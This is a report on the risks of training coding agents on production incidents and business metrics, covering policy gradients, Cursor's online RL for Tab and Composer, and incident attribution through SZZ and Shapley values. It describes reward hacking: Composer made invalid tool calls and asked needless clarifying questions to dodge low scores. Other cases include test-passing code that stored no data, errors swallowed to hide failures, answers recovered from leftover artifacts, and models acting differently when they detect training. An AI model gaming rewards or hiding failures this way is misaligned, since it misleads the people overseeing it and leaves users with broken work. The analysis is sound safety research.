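# Risks of training coding agents on production incidents and business metrics

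## What it means to reward a coding agent on production outcomes

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools for reading files, editing them and running commands, so that it can turn a written request into finished code. Developers train these agents largely by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make whatever it did in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually comes from tests, which are short programs that run the new code and compare the result with the expected one.

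Tests run before software reaches users. A coding agent could in principle learn from scores that come from production, the live system that users depend on, in addition to tests or instead of them. In production, a company can measure how often requests fail, how long they take and whether the service goes down (production metrics), or whether people buy more and come back (business metrics).

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two well-known reinforcement learning researchers, have argued that agents should take their rewards from measured consequences in the world. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) lists error rates, profit and sales among the possible measures. There is also a practical reason to train agents this way. Google Cloud (2025), reporting on the DORA research programme on software delivery, found that AI adoption is still associated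 with less stable releases. If agents write more code and more of it breaks, training them on those failures looks like the direct remedy.

### How reinforcement learning changes an agent

The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action the agent could take in each situation. Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An action is a piece of text, such as a line of code or a command to run. A trajectory records everything the agent wrote and everything the tools returned during one attempt. The reward is a number that scores the attempt, and training searches for weights that maximise the expected reward, $J(\theta)$.

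REINFORCE, a method from 1992, estimates which way to move the weights. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, give the general rule, which for a single starting situation comes to this:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{(R_1-b)\,g_1+(R_2-b)\,g_2+\dots+(R_N-b)\,g_N}{N}, \qquad g_i=\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid s)$$

The left side, $\nabla_\theta J$, is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the expected reward fastest. The starting situation is $s$, say a bug report and a codebase. The agent makes $N$ attempts from that start, $a_i$ is what it wrote in attempt $i$, and $R_i$ is the reward $R$ for that attempt. The baseline $b$ is a reference score, commonly an estimate of the expected reward from that start, so each bracket measures how much better or worse than usual the attempt went. The direction in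 weight space that makes attempt $i$ more probable is $g_i$. Training averages the result over many starting situations.

Suppose the agent tries to fix a bug four times and passes the tests once. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives the passing attempt a weight of +0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. The update raises the probability of everything the agent wrote in the passing attempt, including the parts that had nothing to do with passing. Over many attempts, the effects on irrelevant parts tend to cancel out. Newer algorithms such as PPO and GRPO refine this rule but keep its basic form.

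The formula is the same wherever $R$ comes from, so a developer can replace a test result with an outage record, even a poor one, without changing the algebra. However, the number of attempts available does change. In reinforcement learning, as *SERA* (2026) notes, the model under training also generates the trajectories it learns from. With tests, the agent can try the same bug repeatedly in a sandbox. Each attempt in production is a release to real users, and the agent normally gets only one.

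### What tests leave out

The usual rewards for software tasks come from automatic checks of whether the code compiles, whether it runs correctly, and how much of it the tests exercise. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) classes these as "verifiable tool-grounded" rewards. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team describes how it builds one for the models it trains. The team takes a bug fix already merged on GitHub, separates the fix from its tests, and restores the code to its state before the fix. The tests must fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The agent gets the task description and the old code, and its reward is pass or fail.

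Grading with unit tests takes few resources and scales to very large numbers of tasks, but the team judged that unit tests "cover only a thin layer of intent". Some of their task descriptions pointed to private Slack discussions that the agent could not read. Some tests checked behaviour unrelated to the request, or passed only if the output reproduced a typing error from the original code. Training on faulty tests reinforces wrong code that passes and penalizes correct code that fails. Agents also find shortcuts. Across three benchmarks, a model trained without monitoring passed the tests while using a suspect route, such as looking up the published fix, in an average of 28.57% of attempts.

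*The Verification Horizon* describes how a repair that removes a bug's cause and a workaround that only suppresses its symptoms can both pass the whole test suite. A pass/fail reward then gives them the same score, and the difference may only appear once the software has run for a while.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem into a requirement gap, between what people want and what they wrote down, and a model gap, between the conditions the tests assume and those in the real world. Its example is an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that returns whatever value a user saved under a name. The agent's version delivered about six times the throughput and passed every correctness test, but it stored almost nothing. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the program regenerated them on request. Nobody had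 written down that a store must keep the values people give it, and real values are not predictable. A formal proof would not have helped either, because it covers only the stated requirements under the stated assumptions.

Coding agents can meet a development target and still fail in production. The one direct comparison comes from *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026), in which agents built systems that translate ordinary questions into database queries for a customer. Four of eight runs exceeded the limit on failed queries in the customer's production database, while only two fell short of the accuracy target on the development benchmark. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of coding assistants, also found that many severe failures do not appear as syntax errors or failing tests.

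There is also evidence that judgments from real use can improve an agent. For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team collected 125,528 working sessions between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant, and had a language model label each engineer's reply as approving, neutral or rejecting. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% rejecting and 3.5% approving. An agent trained with these labels scored 28.1% on an internal benchmark, against 14.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, and 59.8% against 54.2% on the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Unlike an outage three weeks after a release, these replies had the advantage of coming within the conversation, from the person who had asked for the work, about the answer just given.

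### From a change to a weight update

A production reward needs a chain of six steps.

1. The agent writes a change, meaning one unit of code or configuration that goes to production. The training system has to keep a record of the situation the agent faced and of what it wrote, because the final step needs both.

2. Reviewers and automated checks approve the change, and the company releases it. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, describe this stage at Meta, where engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day and each goes through automated tests, code review and a canary release. A canary release puts the change on a small share of machines or users first and compares them with the rest. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in its handbook on running large services, gives the arithmetic: a faulty version that fails 20%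 of its requests, on 5% of the traffic, produces an overall error rate of 1%. If the canary group does badly, engineers or an automatic system can order a rollback, which puts the previous version back.

3. Monitoring records what happens next. Telemetry is the data a running system emits about its own behaviour. OpenTelemetry's *Observability Primer* names traces, metrics and logs, which are, roughly, the path of a single request through the system, numbers over time such as an error rate, and written messages about events. An incident is an event in which the service fails or degrades enough to need a response. If an alarm or a person notices it and someone logs it, it becomes a recorded incident. A reward can count no other kind.

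4. Someone attributes the incident, that is, decides which change to charge it to. At Amazon Prime Video, according to Kurup, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, engineers must write a report after an incident that documents the root cause and links the specific code changes responsible.

5. A formula turns the record into a number. The simplest gives −1 to a change charged with an incident and 0 to every other change. A company could weigh incidents by length or severity, or count rollbacks. It could use the change fail rate, the share of releases that go wrong, which Harvey (2026), in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*, traces back to DORA's first study in 2014. Or it could add sales.

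6. The number takes the place of $R$ in the policy gradient, and the training procedure updates the weights. The new version of the agent then writes the next changes. Cursor, which makes a code editor, already runs a loop of this general shape on its users' interactions with the agent.

Companies already take most of these steps for other reasons. They monitor services and write incident reports to fix problems and prevent them from recurring, and a report can help with that even when it attributes the incident to the wrong change or leaves the cause unresolved. Training, however, requires a numerical reward for each change, even when the cause is unknown, and that reward shapes the agent whether or not it is correct.

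### Context, gate and reward

Production data can also improve an agent's work without entering its reward, and people often discuss the different uses together. In the mildest use, the agent reads the data as context while it works. Honeycomb's *How AI Agents Use Production Feedback to Improve Code*, a webinar from a company that sells monitoring software, covers agents that consult live telemetry while debugging. A team can also turn past failures into written instructions. In *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026), agents working on a platform of more than 35 services read a shared file of rules. Of the first 18 rules, 3 came from production errors and 7 from human reviewers. An engineer can find and delete a rule that turns out to be wrong.

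A company can also use production data to decide whether to release a new version of the agent. It gives the new version a small part of the work and keeps the current version if the new one does worse. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* recommends something close to this, with production accuracy as one factor in the decision to release a newly trained model. A faulty measurement can lead the company to release a bad version or reject a good one. Neither version is trained on the measurement, but a company that tests enough versions this way will end up selecting for whatever passes the test.

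A reward goes further because it changes the agent's dispositions. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, observes that learning in the weights can spread a judgment across many future decisions. If an incident is wrongly blamed on a change to the payments code, the agent may also write search or billing code differently, and developers can't undo that by deleting a line of text. The Qwen Team argue that when an imperfect measure becomes the reward, the model learns to exploit the difference between the measure and what people wanted, and that this difference grows with training. A flaw that is tolerable in a dashboard may therefore be unacceptable in a reward. From here on, this report discusses the risks of using production outcomes as a reward.

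Krentsel and colleagues would have engineers use deployment evidence to revise the requirements, the assumed conditions or the tests, and the agent would then work to the revised versions. This is slower than training the agent directly on the incident log, but it means that somebody has to understand an incident before it can influence the agent.

### Two incidents a month

Suppose an agent ships 2,000 changes a month and 1 in 1,000 causes an incident, for a total of about two incidents a month. That rate is plausible, if somewhat low. Liu and colleagues estimate that about 2 in 1,000 changes cause outages. Kurup and colleagues found that about 5% of production commits at Prime Video led to recorded incidents, which would mean 100 a month for this agent. The two companies count different things, so the gap between their rates probably reflects definitions as much as reliability.

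Two incidents a month is a small number to learn from. If incidents occur independently, about 14% of months will have none and another 14% will have four or more, even if the agent doesn't change. If the policy gradient uses a reward of −1 for an incident and 0 otherwise, with the average reward as the baseline, each of the 1,998 changes that seemed harmless gets a weight of +0.001 and each of the other two gets −0.999. Training strongly discourages whatever those two changes contained, even the choice of library. A change with a fault that has not yet caused an incident gets the same slight encouragement as a sound one.

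So a lot depends on two entries in an incident log and on who caused each of them. It can be hard to tell who caused an incident because releases often carry many changes together. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) describes AI agents improving a search-ranking system. The platform tested many changes in one online experiment, and the researchers could not attribute the result to any single change. Even after identifying the change responsible, someone would still have to determine which of the agent's decisions within it caused the damage.

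An incident can also appear long after the change that contributed to it. Krentsel and colleagues describe a program that passes its tests and runs correctly on a graphics processor until a driver update reduces the available memory and the program crashes. The driver update triggered the failure, but the program had needed that much memory from the start. By the time of the crash, the agent may have gone through many weight updates, all made with the change scored as a success.

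A count of two incidents also means little unless we know how many another agent or a human engineer would have caused on the same work. If managers give a new agent the easy tasks, its record will look good whatever its skill. Canary releases partly address this by running the old and new versions of a service side by side, which avoids the simpler before-and-after comparison that Google warns against. But training requires a comparison between different ways of writing the same change.

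The last difficulty is that a coding agent controls part of the record used to judge it, because it writes error handling, log messages and sometimes the alert rules. A change that catches an error and silently discards it lowers the recorded error rate without fixing anything, and a reward based on that rate would favour the change. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend. Krentsel and colleagues want agents to generate monitors for their own software, but say that operators must review those monitors and install independent telemetry, because a monitor built from the same documents as the code may have the same omissions.

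## How Cursor trains its models on live use

The best-documented case of a coding model learning from live use comes from Cursor, the code-editor company. Cursor has described two training loops, one for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit as they type, and one for Composer, an agent that carries out whole requests. Both loops base their rewards on users' reactions rather than production incidents. They still show what can happen when a live signal replaces test results, as Composer soon learned ways to score well without doing the work.

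### Tab and the value of silence

Tab runs every time a user types a character or moves the cursor, which comes to more than 400 million requests a day. Users can accept its suggestions by pressing the Tab key. Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. Cursor wanted Tab itself to stop producing weak suggestions, so it did not train a second model to filter them out.

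In September 2025 Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the reward with a simple example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The expected reward is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns +0.15 on average, so Tab does better by showing it, while one with a 10% chance earns −0.15, so Tab does better by showing nothing. With a reward of $a$ for acceptance and a penalty of $c$ for rejection, the threshold is $c/(a+c)$, so setting both to 0.5 would raise it to 50%. Tab isn't told these probabilities and has to learn from the rewards which situations are above the threshold. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and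 also depends on the size of the suggestion.

Cursor applies the policy gradient to these rewards. The method assumes on-policy data, meaning data from the version of the model being trained, so Cursor releases each updated model to users and collects new reactions. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions probably hardly changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). If users had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject about 49 instead of 70. Assuming people used the two models in similar ways, nearly all of the increase in acceptance rate came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

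However, acceptance is a limited measure of a suggestion's quality. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes how the company first optimised Copilot, its coding assistant, for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub then added other targets, including how many accepted characters remain in the code. An early version trained by reinforcement learning had the opposite problem and padded its completions with comments, so GitHub began penalising unnecessary ones.

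Rejection also has to be defined. When the team behind the training framework RLinf tried to reproduce Cursor's method, they counted a suggestion as rejected if the user made another edit or did not press Tab within ten seconds, so stopping to think could count as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a rise in quality from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, but the team had too few users and used a language model to do the scoring. The result is evidence that the training code works, but it gives little indication of how real programmers would respond.

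*Echo* (Dong, Liang et al., 2026) used live data at Tencent Cloud without an accept-or-reject reward. The system records the code on either side of the cursor and waits until the programmer changes that surrounding code or moves to another file. A language model then trims whatever the programmer left in between to a suitable length, and the system treats the result as the right answer. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. A rejection only shows that a suggestion was wrong, whereas this method also supplies a better one. But if the programmer left a bug in that code, the model learns to reproduce it.

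### The Composer loop

Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, so Cursor can't score its work from a single key press. Most of its reinforcement learning takes place in simulation. To train the version described in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor ran coding tasks in virtual machines and used a copy of its production backend to supply the tools.

Training on real user sessions avoids two problems with simulation. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, argued in March 2026 that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. The model can also sometimes detect whether its environment is fake, and it behaves differently in training than in production, according to Federico Cassano of Cursor in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

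Cursor's editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from these interactions and converts users' responses into rewards, which the training procedure uses to update the model's weights. Cursor then runs evaluations to check the new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) for significant regressions. If it passes, Cursor releases it to users, and their responses feed the next round. The cycle takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues found the signal noisy even with on-policy data and needed large batches to make progress.

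One of the evaluations is CursorBench, which Cursor builds from its own engineers' coding sessions. A published example starts with a user's complaint that a job reported failure even though its second and third attempts had succeeded. The agent has to compare the source code with production logs, which also contain unrelated warnings, and trace the fault to a bug in a build tool. This example uses a production failure as a test question with a known answer, which is much safer than using it as a reward.

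The evaluations can catch a bad update only if they stay independent of the training. *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor's account of a later model, reports that the training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of the company's codebase. This gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench.

### What the A/B test measured

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time, as in a canary release, and compares the results. Agent edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of users, the starting rates or the margins of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable the two smaller differences are.

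An edit may persist because it is correct, because nobody has noticed a fault in it, or because it is just good enough that fixing it isn't worth the trouble. A dissatisfied message is clearer evidence because the user has seen something they dislike, but people who quietly repair the code or give up don't send one. Lower latency benefits a waiting user but doesn't show whether the code works, and a model that attempts less can also answer sooner.

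These measures are probably close to what Cursor rewarded in training. If so, the A/B test shows that training changed the rewarded behaviour as intended with real users. It doesn't independently show that the software became more reliable, because none of the three published figures measures crashes, rollbacks or outages in the programs that users later released.

Cursor has considered slower signals, including whether users switch to another model or leave the product, according to ZenML's summary of a discussion among members of Cursor's team. A cancelled subscription might reflect weeks of bad edits, but it would not show which edits were bad. The team also had doubts about thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which over-represent the people who bother to press them.

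### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer learned two ways of gaming its reward, and both relied on outcomes missing from the data.

The first involved tool calls, the structured requests an agent makes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, such as one with the wrong format. Composer learned to avoid negative reward by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

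Cursor discarded every broken attempt. The policy gradient weights each attempt by $R-b$, where $R$ is its score and $b$ is the baseline, so discarding an attempt had the same effect as giving it an average score of exactly $b$.

Suppose, for illustration, that success earns 1, failure earns 0, and the baseline is 0.6, the average over all tasks. (A separate baseline for each task is hard to estimate when every live request gets a single attempt.) On a hard task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt has an average weight of $0.2-0.6=-0.4$. Training therefore makes honest attempts at such tasks less likely and other outputs more likely. These can include broken calls, which never receive a negative weight. On an easy task with a 90% chance of success, an honest attempt has an average weight of +0.3, so training doesn't discourage it. This fits the pattern Cursor saw. The mechanism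 could produce broken calls without any plan to deceive, although Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate.

Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. In the illustration, a broken call would then score 0 and have a weight of −0.6, making it worse than trying.

In the second hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it would not be penalised for code it had not written. Cursor wanted Composer to ask questions when a request was ambiguous, but the reward function had no point at which asking more questions became worse than doing the work. Without a change, the editing rate would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate, but it has not published the new formula.

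Tab also gets zero reward for doing nothing, which works as intended because its user hasn't asked for anything. A Composer user has asked for work, so when the model avoids it, the user doesn't get what they asked for, and the reward didn't account for that.

The second hack is harder to fix than the first. Cursor could restore the broken calls it had discarded, but an edit the agent never wrote has no result to recover. The developer has to decide how much to penalize needless questions, or how often the agent should edit, and that decision becomes part of the reward.

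Similar gaps can occur in ordinary training. Some developers leave out attempts that exceed a length limit, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites earlier work in which this made output length grow too quickly. Cursor saw no benefit from this in small trials and decided against it. In *Train What You Deploy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a production coding agent on hidden tests and removed aborted or invalid sessions before each update. They don't report that the agent exploited this, but a developer who filters data this way should check whether the share of removed sessions rises during training, especially on hard tasks.

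### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every part of the system that collects and scores reactions is a possible target, but they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, while "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving". If the reward captures what users want, they say, a higher reward means a better model by definition, and each attempt to cheat works like a bug report.

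The argument is persuasive for failures that users notice immediately. If Composer edits the wrong file or writes a program that won't start, the user is likely to complain or undo the change within minutes. A simulated task with weak tests could miss the same failure every time.

Cursor's own examples only partly support the argument. Clarifying questions were a problem because the reward favoured them, and users' reactions to being asked did not correct the model through the score. Cursor caught the behaviour in data from live use, but only because it was watching a separate statistic, the share of responses that contained edits.

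Cheating in simulated training is sometimes caught too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes training tasks in which the agent had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one case the model recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. Cursor found both cases with automated monitoring agents, without involving users. Monitoring seems to have mattered in both simulated training and live use, so the two differ less than the argument implies.

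The argument is weakest when the harm comes late or falls on someone else. Suppose a user asks for a more reliable payment function, and the agent makes it retry whenever the bank is slow to reply. The function works when the user tries it, so the user keeps the edit and doesn't complain, and the agent gets a good score. Three weeks later, the bank has a slow day and some customers pay twice. Those customers are unforgiving, but they aren't Cursor's users, and nothing in the training loop links their complaints to the original edit. This kind of reward therefore favours a fix that fails out of the user's sight over an equally faulty one that fails in front of them.

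Cursor's method trains Composer on early feedback, which usually arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. Cursor expects this to change as agents take on longer tasks and users return only every few hours. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because users would be judging a complete result. It would better measure whether the agent did what the user asked, but users would still give it when the agent handed over the work, probably before the software had been used much in practice.

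### Later accounts, and training on incidents

Cursor's more recent announcements give more space to constructed tasks than to rewards from live use. Composer 2.5 was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. Grok 4.5, which Cursor released with SpaceXAI in July 2026, was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how developers work with agents. However, Cursor says its reinforcement learning used difficult problems, each with a specified way to verify the solution, in environments built by groups of agents. Cursor reports that the later Grok 4.7 had a longer reinforcement learning run, weighted towards problems that take many hours. These announcements do not mention the five-hour loop, which may still be running, but they suggest that users' reactions have not replaced tasks with checkable answers.

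No developer appears to have publicly reported training a coding agent's weights on incidents, outages or rollbacks. A company could be doing this privately, but there are no published results that would show how well it works.

Beckett (2026), a production engineer at the computing company Crusoe, offers a likely reason. A machine can check some of the work of running services, such as capacity forecasts and the arithmetic of reliability targets, but not most of it. Feedback on the rest is slow and probabilistic, and often comes only through incidents. The same action can also be right in one state of the system and catastrophic in another. His follow-up, *a world model for operations* (2026), contrasts this with code, which a machine can compile and test a million times, and concludes that production engineering has no readily available automated reward to train against. Cursor avoided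 this shortage by rewarding something plentiful. Tab handles 400 million requests a day, while the agent in the earlier example made 2,000 changes a month and produced only two incidents.

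## Tracing an incident to a change and to a decision within it

When a user rejects one of Cursor's suggestions, the training system has a record of which suggestion it was. An outage comes with no record of which change caused it, so engineers or software have to work that out. The training procedure then has to distribute the penalty across everything the agent wrote while making that change.

For serious incidents, companies usually rely on a post-incident review. Engineers reconstruct the timeline from logs and release records, agree on the causes and write a report like the ones at Prime Video. A careful review probably gives the best label available, but it can take days of skilled work, and the report often lists several causes of different kinds. Researchers have tried to produce the label faster with software that works backwards from the repaired code or starts from the alerts that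 fire during an incident.

### Working back from the repair

SZZ, the best-known method for working back from a repair, takes its name from the initials of Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It operates on commits, the sets of edits that programmers save to a project's history in one step. Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, describe the procedure:

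1. Find the commit that fixed the bug, by matching bug reports with commit messages that mention the report's number or repeat its description.
2. Compare the code before and after the fix to get the lines that the fix changed.
3. Look up, for each of those lines, which earlier commit last modified it. Version control systems store this information, and in Git the command is called "blame".
4. Discard any commit made after someone reported the bug, and label the rest as bug-introducing.

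SZZ assumes that the last change to a line before its repair introduced the fault. Suppose one agent writes a payment function that can charge a customer twice, and a month later a second agent renames a variable on the faulty line. When an engineer then repairs the line, SZZ attributes the fault to the second agent's renaming because it was the most recent change. A reward based on this label gives the harmless renaming −1 and the faulty change 0.

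Later variants remove some of these errors by skipping comments, blank lines and formatting, and some also skip refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does. Others choose a single commit from the candidates. R-SZZ takes the most recent. V-SZZ, which looks for the origin of security flaws, traces the lines back to the earliest commit that modified them, according to *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026). For a line with a long history, the two variants can therefore select commits made years apart by different authors.

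There are some causes that no SZZ variant can find. If a fix only adds lines, such as a missing check, there is no earlier version of those lines to look up. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), a study of the Linux kernel, describes bugs whose cause and repair are in different files, and bug-introducing commits that the filters discard because they contain refactoring or serve several purposes. SZZ also cannot find a bug that came from an outside dependency, like the driver update in the earlier example. If an incident ends with a restart or extra servers, there may be no repaired code to trace.

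Measuring how often SZZ is wrong requires knowing which commit actually introduced each bug. The 2005 paper included no such measurement, and researchers checked most later variants by hand on between 25 and 365 fixes, in projects they had not written themselves. For better evidence, Rosa and colleagues searched 19.6 million GitHub commits for messages in which the developer who fixed a bug also named the commit that introduced it, as in "fix bug in comparator introduced by e58f75d". After a manual check, 1,930 fixes remained, about one in every 10,000 commits. Rosa and colleagues ran nine variants on them and found fixes on which all nine failed. The 1,930 bugs may also be easier to trace than average, because a developer knew the origin of each one and recorded it.

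A company can't assume that an error rate from such a study applies to its own code. Higo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SZZBench* that each real case mixes several features of a project's history, so an overall score doesn't show why a tool fails. They built 279 small artificial histories in which the right answer is certain, and compared each tool with 26 naive rules, such as always picking the second commit. A company could use such tests to find out which of its own habits, such as frequent refactoring, would mislead the tool.

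LLM4SZZ, a newer method, gives a language model the fix and each candidate commit and asks it whether the candidate introduced the bug. But even a fairly accurate tool would harm training when incidents are rare. If 80% of its attributions were correct, about five of 24 incidents in a year would be blamed on the wrong change, and the changes that caused those five would be treated as successes.

### Working from the alerts

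During an incident, engineers have no repair to work back from, so they have to reason from symptoms. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents do this. (SRE is site reliability engineering, the job of keeping services running.) An agent looks after a live test application for 90 minutes, while the benchmark introduces about sixty faults that the agent has to notice through alerts. Many of the faults are plausible code changes that pass the service's unit tests. For each fault, the agent earns a third of a point for linking the right alerts to an incident, a third for naming the faulty service and the file or setting responsible, and a third for repairing it in time.

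The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. This understates how well the agents diagnosed faults, because a method that traced every fault correctly but repaired none would score only 66.7, and because each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes. The ambiguity of the alerts is more relevant to attribution than this score. In the three test applications, 39%, 76% and 47% of alerts could be matched to more than one active fault, based on when they fired and which services each fault could affect.

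If each alert had one true source, a tool that had only this information and guessed among the faults that fitted would be wrong on at least half of the ambiguous alerts, or about 20%, 38% and 24% of all alerts in the three applications. A better tool would also read logs and source code. The researchers deliberately made the overlap high, with around six faults active at a time. A real service normally has fewer faults at once, but it may have many more possible causes to check, because at a company like Meta thousands of harmless changes can go out in the hours before an incident.

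The tool must also be able to conclude that no change was responsible. Tian and colleagues cite a study of a large cloud service in which code and configuration bugs caused 39.5% of severe incidents. The rest came from causes such as failed dependencies, infrastructure, deployment and networks, so a system that attributed every incident to code or configuration would have been wrong about most of them.

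### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

Engineers sometimes identify the faulty change with confidence and still find several other causes. On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes. The outage lasted from 16:20 UTC until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), and also disrupted Teams, SharePoint and other services. Microsoft (2026) gave its final explanation in a post-incident report on 20 November, which replaced a preliminary report from five days earlier.

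The outage originated in a July update to the gateway servers that handle network traffic for Microsoft 365. The update fixed an earlier problem, passed load tests, spread worldwide over several weeks and ran for more than three months without visible trouble. But it contained a latent defect, a fault that has no effect until particular conditions trigger it. Under certain loads, processes on a server competed for a lock, which makes them wait their turn for a shared resource. Requests piled up until the server ran out of processor time and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*).

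Three conditions then coincided: planned maintenance had reduced the number of working servers, Teams traffic had moved from a separate gateway onto the one Exchange Online uses, and North American traffic reached its daily peak. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), which quotes the preliminary report at length, adds that the Teams traffic had moved about 15 hours before the main outage, after a failure in Teams itself, and that isolated servers began to fail in some regions during those hours.

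Automatic rerouting turned these failures into a global outage. When a server stopped responding, the traffic system sent its users to servers that still worked, as it should. Those servers had the same defect, and the extra load made them more likely to fail too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive. Engineers needed about three hours to establish that total traffic had not risen and that load was moving from the failed servers to the others. The divisions between groups of servers should have contained the failure, but a separate issue prevented this.

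Restarted servers failed again as soon as the waiting traffic reached them. Microsoft's usual rollback tools could not quickly undo a change from months earlier, so engineers wrote an update that restored the old code path.

SZZ would probably have found the July update, because the repair restored the earlier code and so most likely replaced the lines written in July. It would not have found the maintenance, the Teams traffic or the time of day, because none of them is a line in that code.

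### One outage or four

To turn this outage into a reward, a company needs a rule for dividing the blame. The analysis here assumes that the outage would not have happened if the defect or any one of the three conditions had been absent. Microsoft's statements support this only in part. According to the final report, the conditions would have been harmless without the defect. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026) reports Microsoft's view that the lost capacity alone would not have caused the outage. Neither statement settles whether the defect and only two of the conditions would have been enough to cause it.

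Let $N$ be the set of four causes, and let $v(S)$ be 1 if the causes in a set $S$ are enough to produce the outage and 0 if they are not. The "but for" test, familiar from law, asks whether the outage would have happened without cause $i$. It charges

$$c_i=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})=1-0=1$$

to each cause. The four charges add up to four incidents, although only one took place.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, always hands out exactly one incident here. Imagine adding the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and charging each cause with the average difference it makes when it arrives. Four causes have 24 orders. The outage starts only when the last cause arrives, and each cause comes last in 6 of the 24 orders, so

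$$\phi_i=\frac{6}{24}=\frac14$$

The table compares the rules in this and two other situations.

| Situation | "But for" charge per cause | "But for" total | Shapley charge per cause | Shapley total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four causes, all necessary | 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Three causes, all necessary | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Two faults, either of which is enough | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

An example of the bottom row is two changes in the same release that would each crash the service on its own. Removing only one would not have prevented the crash, so neither counts as a cause under the "but for" test.

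If a coding agent had written the July fix, it would get −1 under "but for" and −0.25 under Shapley. The size of a reward matters mainly in comparison with other rewards, since a developer can multiply them all by four. A change that crashes a service on its own gets −1 under both rules. Under Shapley, the July defect therefore counts as only a quarter as bad as such a crash, even one that lasted five minutes, because the defect needed three fairly ordinary conditions to do its damage. Weighting incidents by length would correct this, but it would also penalize the author for how far the failure spread, which depended on the rerouting.

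The "but for" rule keeps the full penalty for the July fix, but it also gives the full penalty to every other contributor. If another agent had scheduled the maintenance, it would also get −1, and training would make it less likely to schedule maintenance that Microsoft considers normal. Under either rule, no agent receives the penalty for peak traffic, because no agent controls when North Americans use their email.

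The Shapley share also depends on how many factors the investigators list. In the preliminary report, Microsoft named three main factors and mentioned the traffic peak only as the time of the outage. In the final report, it named the defect and three conditions. The author's share would have fallen from a third to a quarter, although the code was the same. If the company also counted the failed divisions between server groups, it would fall to a fifth.

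Neither rule gives the author credit for fixing the problem in the July update. Any other incidents the fix prevented are not in the log.

### Triggers and defects

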